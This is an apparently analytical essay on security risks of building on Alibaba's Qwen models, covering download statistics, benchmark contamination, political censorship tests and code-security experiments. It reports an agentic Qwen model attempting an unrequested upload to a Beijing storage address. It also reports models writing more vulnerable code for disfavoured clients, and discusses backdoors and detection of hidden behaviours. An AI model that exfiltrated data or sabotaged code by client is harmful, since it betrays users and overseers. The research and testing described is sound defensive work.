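# Is worldwide reliance on Alibaba's Qwen as a base model a security risk?

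## Who builds on Qwen, and what could go wrong

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. The models generate text and code, and several also process images and video. Alibaba has published hundreds of them for anyone to download, mostly under licences that permit commercial use. Developers around the world now use them as the starting point for their own models and products.

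Critics who see this reliance as a security risk point to Chinese state censorship, insecure or sabotaged code, and dependence on a company that answers to Beijing. Others reply that a model which users can inspect, retrain and run offline is safer than any foreign online service. "Using Qwen" covers several activities with different risks, though both sides often speak of it as one.

### From download to renamed product

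A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a small amount of code that runs them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for download, usually without the training data. A base model is any model that others build on.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, for example, in two versions in September 2024. It first trained the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and saved the result, called the pretrained checkpoint. This version continues whatever text it receives, so it is a poor assistant. Alibaba then trained a copy further, to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and published it as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruct checkpoint. Both are on Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers share open models.

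In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, took the pretrained checkpoint and trained it on answers generated by R1, its own much larger model. Training an existing model further is called fine-tuning, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a derivative, a term that also covers compressed and merged versions of a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts the model's downloads at 24.7 million by May 2026, slightly more than those of Alibaba's own instruct checkpoint of the same size.

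A software firm could then download DeepSeek's version, fine-tune it on customer-service transcripts, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request) telling it to call itself "Ava". The firm's customers would see neither Alibaba's name nor DeepSeek's, but the weights would still contain most of what the model learned in Alibaba's original training.

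The firm in this example runs the weights on machines it owns or rents, which is local use. If it sent its requests to Alibaba's app or servers instead, that would be hosted use.

### What the counts measure

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August. That is 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, according to a passage of the report that the advisory firm Constellation Research reproduced. Developers had been adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. Qwen had a little under twice as many derivatives as its nearest rival, Google, whose models had 82,506.

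Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported an emailed statement in which Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives and more than 3 billion downloads in six months. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared these claims with Hugging Face's figures and found 2,045 million Qwen downloads for the year so far. Alibaba's download figure is nearly 50% higher than Hugging Face's, and its derivative figure is about double. Neither gap changes Qwen's lead, since Google had 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million.

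Part of the difference may come from how each source defines a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Qwen had more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model its uploader had tagged with the name. Alibaba may have used a similarly broad definition, or added models from ModelScope, its own distribution site.

The trend is harder to dispute. Lambert and Brand, whose ATOM Project also campaigns for American investment in open models, track about 1,500 leading models monthly. Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share for all Chinese models in February was 70%, so Qwen accounted for nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models. The February figure may be a peak, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. From May 2025 on, Qwen's share did not fall below about 40%, while Meta and Google had roughly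 10% each.

None of this shows how many organisations run Qwen, or for what. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server that holds a model's files. Automated software tests make such requests constantly, and they tend to use small models, where Qwen is strongest. Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers adds one to the count. If the bank fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private, that derivative isn't counted. Even published derivatives can be missed, because the tallies rely on uploaders to label the parent model. "Ava", uploaded without that label, would count as an original work.

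Qwen's share of downloads depends heavily on how they are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per model per day. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Qwen's own account drew 4.6% of downloads, DeepSeek's drew 9.6%, and lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, drew 16.4%. These shares understate Qwen's reach because the totals include image and speech models, and because repackaged copies of Qwen are credited to the repackager. They also predate Qwen's steepest growth. Even so, they differ greatly from the shares based on raw downloads.

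The leader is different again on a measure closer to actual use. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many models, records how much text each one processes. Chinese models handled 72.7% of the open-model traffic in Lambert and Brand's sample in January 2026, but DeepSeek (31.1%) and the phone maker Xiaomi (27.2%) had the largest shares. The sample includes only each month's ten busiest open models, and Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and selection of models are unrepresentative.

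The counts show that Qwen is the most common starting point for published derivatives, by a wide margin. For a security assessment, it would be more useful to know which hospitals, ministries and software firms run Qwen and what data and systems it can reach, but no public dataset records this.

### Companies and national projects

Users can therefore be identified only from their own statements. Airbnb is the best-known case. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, alongside models from several other developers. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, is another user.

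Many lists of American companies that depend on Qwen wrongly include the code editor Cursor, whose own coding model is built on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The mistake is easy to make because a House investigation covers Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash together, and Hugging Face mentions Airbnb and Cursor as companies that work with open models without saying which models each uses.

Governments that want AI in their own languages also have reason to build on an existing model, because fine-tuning one costs a small fraction of training a new one. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3-32B. Other versions are built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, so the project does not depend entirely on Qwen.

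South Korea's sovereign AI initiative, which began in mid-2025, set out to avoid such borrowing. It chose five developers to produce domestic models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. In January 2026 critics pointed out that Naver Cloud's entry contained a vision encoder from Qwen2.5, the component that converts an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver acknowledged this but said the core of the model was its own work. Later that month the government dropped the company from the programme for failing its test of independence. The complaint was about originality, and nobody had to show that the encoder did anything harmful. But the episode shows that developers can build a single Qwen component into another model, which would easily be left out of a count of Qwen derivatives.

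### A research field that leaned on one family

Academic researchers also rely heavily on Qwen, and this has already done measurable harm to research. The harm has nothing to do with the Chinese government.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is behind much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. A model writes several answers to a problem whose solution is known, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. By 2025, Qwen had become the "de facto choice" for open research on this method, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) put it.

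Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with spurious ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and deciding each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4. The same spurious rewards left the scores of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models roughly unchanged or lowered them. When the team re-ran two published training methods that had looked impressive on Qwen, the gains often disappeared on other model families.

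The revised paper by Shao and colleagues argues that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics by amplifying an existing habit, without teaching it anything. The training algorithm limits how far one update can raise the probability of any word, in proportion to the probability the word already has. With a typical limit of 20%, a word at probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a word at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards cancel out on average, but the limit favours common behaviour, which gradually becomes more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, the habit was to reason in Python code without running it. Answers written that way were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest, and their frequency rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

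Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model did so for any problem. The group then trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards did not.

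Later work has complicated this account. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from the update limit is too small to teach a model anything, and found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ as well. The Qwen team made QwQ, and one of the authors works at Alibaba, so the Llama result counts for more. Stronger evidence comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, who used OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish versions saved throughout training. They trained two of these versions, one from the end of general pretraining and one from just after the switch to more specialised data, on identical answers with identical coin-toss rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The best single run went from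 13.5% to 80%. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers cannot explain the result.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause as unsettled, which seems right. The leak itself is harder to doubt, because skill at algebra does not explain how a model could complete half of a test word for word. Gains from random rewards are evidently not limited to Qwen or to contaminated tests, even if they are largest for Qwen on the benchmarks that everyone used.

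Any model family in the same position, including an American one, could have misled the field. The problem was slow to diagnose because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer the leak from the model's behaviour instead of searching the data for the test problems. Such secrecy is now normal. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

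### Five risks, and what local use does about them

People who call Qwen a security risk may mean any of five things, and local use removes only one of them.

**Data sent to the developer.** When Alibaba hosts the model, users' prompts and documents go to its servers, where Chinese law applies. When users run the model locally, their data stays with them, because a file of weights cannot open a network connection. This is the best argument from Qwen's defenders, and it holds for a model that only returns text. It may not hold when the model works as an agent, because the software around it carries out the commands it writes. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere, which sells competing models, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running in a sealed test environment, to write a rule for detecting malware. The model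 instead issued commands that listed files, read the network settings and attempted to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.

The environment had no route to the internet, so the upload failed. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, that repeating the same prompt produced a normal answer, and that outside researchers thought a quirk of training was a likelier cause than espionage. Their explanation is plausible, since a model trained on a lot of Alibaba Cloud code might well reproduce an Alibaba Cloud address. Whatever the cause, users can remove the risk by running the model locally and blocking outgoing connections from any machine where an agent runs.

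**Slanted answers.** A model may refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them with the official line. These tendencies are part of the downloaded weights, and derivative models may inherit them. Running the model locally does not remove them, but it does let the user retrain the model.

**Insecure output or hidden triggers.** A model might write code with security holes, or it might contain a backdoor, a deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word or circumstance (the trigger) is present. These flaws too would come with the weights. Because the weights are published, anyone can test for them, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers, so being open to inspection provides less assurance than it does for ordinary software.

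**Loss of future supply.** Alibaba cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and those copies will keep working, but they will become outdated. Interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average before users move on to a newer one, according to Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether Alibaba will keep publishing successors. In August 2026, it promised to release the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, within about a week, the state-run Global Times reported (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November, it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, so outsiders can use it only through a hosted service (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

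Qwen is still releasing smaller models, including a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model that appeared on its Hugging Face page in early December. Since models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, closing only the flagship would not affect most people who build on Qwen. A government order could affect them, though, and The Next Web reported in August that Beijing was weighing curbs on overseas access to the country's best models. Running models locally would only delay the effects of such an order.

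**Misuse by third parties.** Criminals can download Qwen, train away its refusals and use it for fraud or hacking. They can do this whether or not Airbnb uses it for customer service, so a company that switches to another supplier is no safer from them. Every capable open-weight model carries the same risk, wherever it comes from. This risk is relevant to whether developers should publish weights at all, which is a separate question from whether to rely on Alibaba's.

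## Tests of political censorship in Qwen and its derivatives

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to keep its output within political limits. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Models must also uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews, as IANS reported in *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026).

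Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve the mainland public, and anoni.net found no provision on publishing weights. The rules therefore don't clearly oblige Alibaba to censor the models it uploads to Hugging Face. But Alibaba also runs Qwen as a service in China, and training one compliant model is presumably simpler than maintaining two.

A company can censor a model with a filter on its servers, which doesn't affect downloaded copies. It can also train the model on sensitive questions paired with acceptable responses until those responses become the most likely. This censorship is in the weights, so every copy has it. The trained response may be a refusal or steering, an answer that follows the official Chinese line. Alibaba seems to use both filters and training. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Qwen3 in May 2025 and found the open-weight models broadly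 censored on topics critical of China. It also recorded many errors from the hosted Qwen-Max and interpreted them as a second layer of censorship.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*), asked nine models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often than the others and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All nine refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and other models. Because the study is observational, it cannot separate the effect of Chinese rules from other differences between developers.

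Comparisons by country also depend on which models represent each country. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones and gave them to four Chinese and four American models. The Chinese models' extra refusals fell more on political requests than on non-political ones, by 18.4 percentage points. But when the team reassigned the country labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the difference.

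Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. The team wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the cities were Beijing and Shanghai than when they were Washington and Atlanta, or invented places. General caution about political requests would not explain this difference. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could lead people to act together.

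### Steering

Counting refusals misses answers that repeat the Chinese government's position. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested several generations of Qwen with 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda), and the averages exclude refusals. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused one question and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3-8B refused four and averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5.00. On parallel questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, all the models scored about 1.

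Refusals fell from 25% to zero between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so an auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that censorship had disappeared. Frank concludes that steering has replaced refusal. The results are better evidence that counting refusals misses censorship than that Qwen has shifted from refusal to steering, because Qwen2.5 was already steering most of its answers in 2024 and the fall in refusals amounts to four questions out of 16. Such small sets can be misleading, as Frank found when a first screen with eight prompts made Moonshot's Kimi K2 appear 88 points more restrictive about China than about Western parallels. With 32 prompts, the difference was nine points.

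Using Gemini as the judge is another weakness. In a related task, a human reader agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled as evasive about the Party. The steering is real, though. In a separate review, human readers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, with substantial agreement between two readers. Nobody has checked Qwen3.5's perfect scores this way.

Qwen has also produced guidelines that read like a description of this behaviour. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) quoted the model's guidelines for answers about China, which included "Avoid any specific and negative statements." For other countries, it was to stay "neutral and objective". Models can output instructions they were never given, so this is weak evidence of what Alibaba told Qwen to do. Some people in China do see a use for steering models' answers. A journalism professor at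 Fudan University wrote in a Central Propaganda Department journal that generative AI might supply an alternative to "Western-centrism", according to China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026).

### One model, 87% or 22%

In autumn 2026 two companies published tests of the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic AI reported that 98 of 113 answers (86.7%) were censored. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) found propaganda in 22% of answers. Both companies also released a corrected version of the model, and the last row of the table gives its score.

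| | Interpretic AI | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | Prompts drawn from English-language sources |
| Questions | The 113 politically sensitive ones in Pan and Xu's set | 803, on seven subjects including education and the environment |
| What counts | The judge considers the answer censored | The answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own |
| Judge | A language model, not named | Grok 4.7, which must quote the offending phrase |
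| Original model | 86.7% | 22% |
| Corrected model | 3.5% | 0.9% |

If the model replies to a question about the Tiananmen killings that it cannot discuss the subject, Interpretic's judge would presumably call the reply censored. Under Nous's definition, the reply isn't propaganda because it endorses nothing. It would lower only a separate score, from 0 to 5, for how many required facts the answer contains. If the model instead wrote that the government had acted correctly to restore order, both tests would flag the answer. A question about a Chinese environmental statute would appear only in Nous's test, and the model might well answer it without slant.

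The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference, since Interpretic used only sensitive ones. Language also adds to the difference, but nobody has changed one factor at a time, so how much each contributes is a guess. In another test, the German company Aleph Alpha questioned models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, as Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reported. That test defined failure broadly, counting refusals and evasions as well as propaganda.

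A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would encounter the slant, but comparisons within one test are more useful. On Nous's questions, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Mistral's Large 4 produced propaganda in 0.3% to 0.6% of answers, compared with 15% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 16% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Scores for facts differ much less clearly by country. Qwen averaged 2.32, Gemma 2.58 and GLM 3.10, so a missing fact may be due to a lack of knowledge as easily as to censorship.

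### Language, setting and exceptions

Chinese models differ in how strongly they favor China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov 2026) describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked models hundreds of open-ended questions about China in five languages and scripts. Qwen3.8-Max ranked near the top for pro-China lean, just behind DeepSeek R1. But when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and then described the documentation. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked just below Google's Gemini 4 Argon for pro-China lean. So Chinese rules evidently allow models that are much more critical of China than Qwen, at least in some settings.

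Most of the models leaned further towards Beijing in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. American models showed this too, but much less. Ozerov suspected that a model infers from the language what kind of user it has, and tested this with system prompts that placed the model inside a company in a particular country. Stating that the company was American generally reduced the lean. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software typically reduced it as well.

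Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and models then reasoned more about what response the tester expected. Anyone deploying Qwen should therefore test it with their product's languages and system prompt. An English chatbot test might understate censorship in a customer-service agent in Taiwan and overstate it in a coding tool in Texas.

### What derivatives inherit

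If the slant is in the weights, products built on Qwen may show it even when no one asks them about Chinese politics. The Israeli-founded company Hirundo, which repairs models for business customers, tested this on decision models, small models that other software uses to decide whether to answer, search for or block a request. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports results for 17 of them, all built on Qwen. Users had downloaded the originals about 1.2 million times in the previous month.

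Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of requests, each with one about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. It then had models rate how strongly each request deserved restriction, from 0 to 100. Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 rated the requests about China 16 points higher on average, which does not mean that it blocked 16% more of them. OpenAI's decision model showed practically no difference (−0.2), but Google's rated the requests about China 5.1 points higher, so some bias exists without Qwen.

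Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' data, but the evidence supports this only in part. Hirundo's patch alters only the Qwen component, and it reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in every model that had a sizeable one, with almost no change in accuracy. But the gap varied widely among models built on the same version of Qwen. Among those built on Qwen3.8-27B, it was 10.1 points for Cloudflare's clef, 12.2 for AutoTrust's model, 16.0 for Perplexity's and 23.1 for vLLM Semantic Router's d3. Among those built on Qwen3.5-2B, it was 11.0 for StartLux's model and only 1.3 for Base Labs' joey-1. Qwen looks like the common source, but what each vendor added evidently made the bias stronger or weaker. Joey-1 also shows that a derivative can have very little bias without Hirundo's patch.

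Deliberate retraining can achieve more. Nous Research fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to produce Arete-27B, using a model called Inkling as the teacher. Propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98. Nous removed training prompts that overlapped with the test. However, Nous said it aimed to "reinforce Western values", so a buyer who wants neutrality would also need to check for the teacher's biases.

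Editing the weights or the model's internal activity is quicker than retraining, but it can damage the model's factual recall. Frank identified a pattern of activity in Qwen3-8B that marks a subject as politically sensitive, and removed it while the model was running. The model stopped refusing, but it named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor in one case, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Only 1% of the answers were accurate. The same operation on three other models caused no such confusion.

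This matters for Interpretic's result because its corrected model was also made by editing the weights. A judge that checks only for censorship would pass an answer about Pearl Harbor. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and it has not published code or a paper describing the edit.

All these before-and-after figures come from Interpretic, Nous and Hirundo, which each have a corrected model to promote. Hirundo also sells the correction as a service. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Interpretic's figures or of Hirundo's earlier ones. Vals offers the closest thing to an outside check. Ozerov confirms that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing than the original, but reports that the original lean "can still creep out". A company that buys or downloads a corrected model should repeat the tests after its own fine-tuning.

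### Whether the pretrained checkpoint is cleaner

If all the slant came from the instruction training that turns Qwen's pretrained checkpoint into the instruct checkpoint, a developer could avoid it by starting from the pretrained one.

There is good evidence that Qwen models retain much of the information they withhold. A CBS News report, *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". But Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models which usually gave false answers about Tiananmen or Falun Gong occasionally gave correct ones. The models must therefore have learned the facts in pretraining and later become unlikely to state them. Fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China led the models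 to state more of the facts, although no method the team tried removed every false answer.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for signs of censorship in a model's internal activity. The method trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measures where the two still differ on 518 groups of new prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on sensitive Chinese politics was about five standard deviations above that on harmless prompts. The paper attributes this to Qwen's post-training, because a comparison of Llama 2 before and after its own instruction training showed no such peak. The signal was weaker than for any of the backdoors in the study, and it cannot show whether Alibaba intended the behaviour.

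*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, searching for patterns of activity that only one of them had. It found a pattern in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening this pattern produced propaganda, and weakening it produced more truthful answers. The study also found a similar pattern in a DeepSeek derivative of Qwen3-8B, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the patterns came from. Both models in the main comparison had already been through instruction training, so the study does not show when in training the slant arose.

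Pretraining also contributes, because models everywhere learn partly from state media, which is most plentiful in the languages of countries that control their press. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that in the languages of countries with the tightest press control, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time, compared with 54% for the languages of countries with a good press-freedom record. Claude is American, so Chinese instruction training cannot be the cause.

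Starting from the pretrained checkpoint should therefore avoid many of the refusals and much of the steering, but keep whatever bias the model learned from Chinese-language text. None of these studies tested this directly by fine-tuning both of Qwen's checkpoints on the same neutral data and asking them the same political questions. The fine-tuning data also matters, because a developer who trains the pretrained checkpoint on a censored model's answers can reintroduce the slant. The base model seems to matter too. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself, possibly because Llama had never been censored.

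### When slant is a security matter

A false answer about Tiananmen is a serious fault in a history tutor but matters little in a bot that handles refunds. Political slant becomes a security risk when it affects decisions that the Chinese state has an interest in and the people relying on the model are unlikely to notice.

Users can easily spot some failures. For example, The Decoder reported in *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* that the AI assistant on Boox e-book readers began blocking the words "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname for Xi Jinping. But users usually don't see a decision model's scores. Suppose a ministry uses such a model to choose which reports reach its analysts, and holds back anything rated above 50. A report on a protest in Brazil scores 40 and gets through. If the model had a gap like that of Perplexity's model, an equivalent report on a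 protest in China would score 56, and the analysts would never learn that it existed, which would benefit Beijing even if nobody had planned it.

According to Ozerov, models introduced smaller distortions into some routine office tasks by inserting official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China, and OpenAI's latest image model did so too. An editor would probably catch this in a diplomatic briefing, but an automated pipeline that labels thousands of maps or customer addresses might run without anyone checking its output. Estonia's foreign intelligence agency says DeepSeek also "conceals key information" when asked about security, Axios reported.

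For uses like these, a buyer can compare the model's answers to matched requests about China and other countries, and involve a person or a second model from another developer in the decision. Political tests cannot show whether the same model also writes less secure code for some clients than for others, which Hirundo reported of Qwen3-Coder in October.

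## Experiments on insecure code, hijacking and backdoors

The first evidence that a Chinese model may write less secure code for clients whom Beijing dislikes came from tests of DeepSeek, and Qwen was not included until 2026. Three studies keep the programming task fixed and change a few words in the system prompt about who the code is for. Those words are irrelevant to the task, so they should not affect how secure the code is.

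### Same task, different client

The largest experiment is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks under 121 descriptions of the client and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It ran the downloaded weights, so server-side filters could not have affected the answers. Another language model scored the security of each answer.

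When no client was named, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. Each description produced 250 answers, so 68 of the Tibet answers were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, a few gaps this large would appear by chance. But the descriptions that produced significantly worse code included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and chance alone is unlikely to explain that pattern. Errors by the scoring model are a smaller concern, because it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 sampled answers, and random errors would tend to hide a gap rather than create one.

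CrowdStrike also tested a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It behaved much like R1 and was often more extreme, so distillation can apparently carry this bias into another company's model. This is slightly surprising, because Casademunt and colleagues found far fewer political falsehoods in a distilled Llama than in R1 itself. DeepSeek made its popular Qwen derivative the same way, but CrowdStrike reports no results for it.

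For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the US government contractor Booz Allen tested Qwen3-Coder, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. When the system prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's score fell by 18%.

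The 130% figure has become the most quoted number about Qwen's code, but it rests on little data. Booz Allen's technical appendix counts 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the client, each pairing would have seven or eight programs, covering several different tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important pairings may have more, but it gives no margin of error. Refusals may also have skewed the comparison. If Qwen refused some tasks for the federal agency that it accepted for a neutral client, the two scores are based on different mixes of tasks.

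The report, which mentions "more than 2,800 trials", also shows signs of haste. Its appendix says the Chinese models refused the China-related version of a set of government tasks "in all cases", but no model in the appendix's chart of refusals exceeds 80%. The results are a reason to test Qwen3-Coder further, but I would not rely on the exact size of the increase.

### What Hirundo's numbers support

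A cleaner test of Qwen came in October. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes how Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo ran each finished app, attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as hackable if at least one attack worked. This method avoids relying on a language model's opinion of the code.

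Of the 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 70% were hackable, compared with 59% of the 190 for a Chinese one. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is this 11-percentage-point gap in relative terms (70 divided by 59). On a simple two-sided test, a gap at least this large would appear about 2.4% of the time if the client made no difference (p = 0.024). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 20.6 points, so the true gap could be trivial or about twice the 11 points observed.

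Hirundo reported two other gaps, then repeated all three comparisons after removing the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The percentages below come from *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), and the p-values come from applying the same simple test to Hirundo's group sizes.

| Comparison | Original model | p | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
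| Hackable: US v. Chinese defence contractor | 70% v. 59% | 0.02 | 56% v. 55% |
| Leaks users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group v. neutral client | 47% v. 37% | 0.02 | 26% v. 30% |
| Hackable, with an instruction to write secure code: US defence contractor v. neutral client | 74% v. 59% | 0.03 | 49% v. 48% |

Each gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own, but none is after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three because there are three comparisons. That correction is conservative, and all three gaps are in the direction Hirundo expected, so an effect is still more likely than not. But the evidence is too weak to justify Luria's word "proves".

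Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. If the client made no difference on any task, the chance that at least one of 11 independent tests would still show a gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Hirundo's p-value is valid for the chosen task if it generated all 190 apps per client after the trial, but too low if it included apps from the trial. Either way, the gap on an average task is probably smaller than 11 points.

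Luria also argues that the political alignment must have caused the gaps, because removing it from the model removed them. The figures support this only weakly. The fall from an 11-point gap to a 1-point gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.16), although the change for the Hong Kong group is better supported. The modified model also leaked less for neutral clients, 30% against 37% for the original, so the procedure may have improved its code in general. anoni.net notes that the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral client, so some of the effect may come from the words "defence contractor", whatever the country.

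Nobody outside Hirundo seems to have confirmed or refuted the original conclusions. Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on them, but anoni.net had found no third-party replication by 1 November. Booz Allen's study is the closest to a replication. It tested Qwen3-Coder with American government clients and found a gap in the same direction, but used different tasks and scoring.

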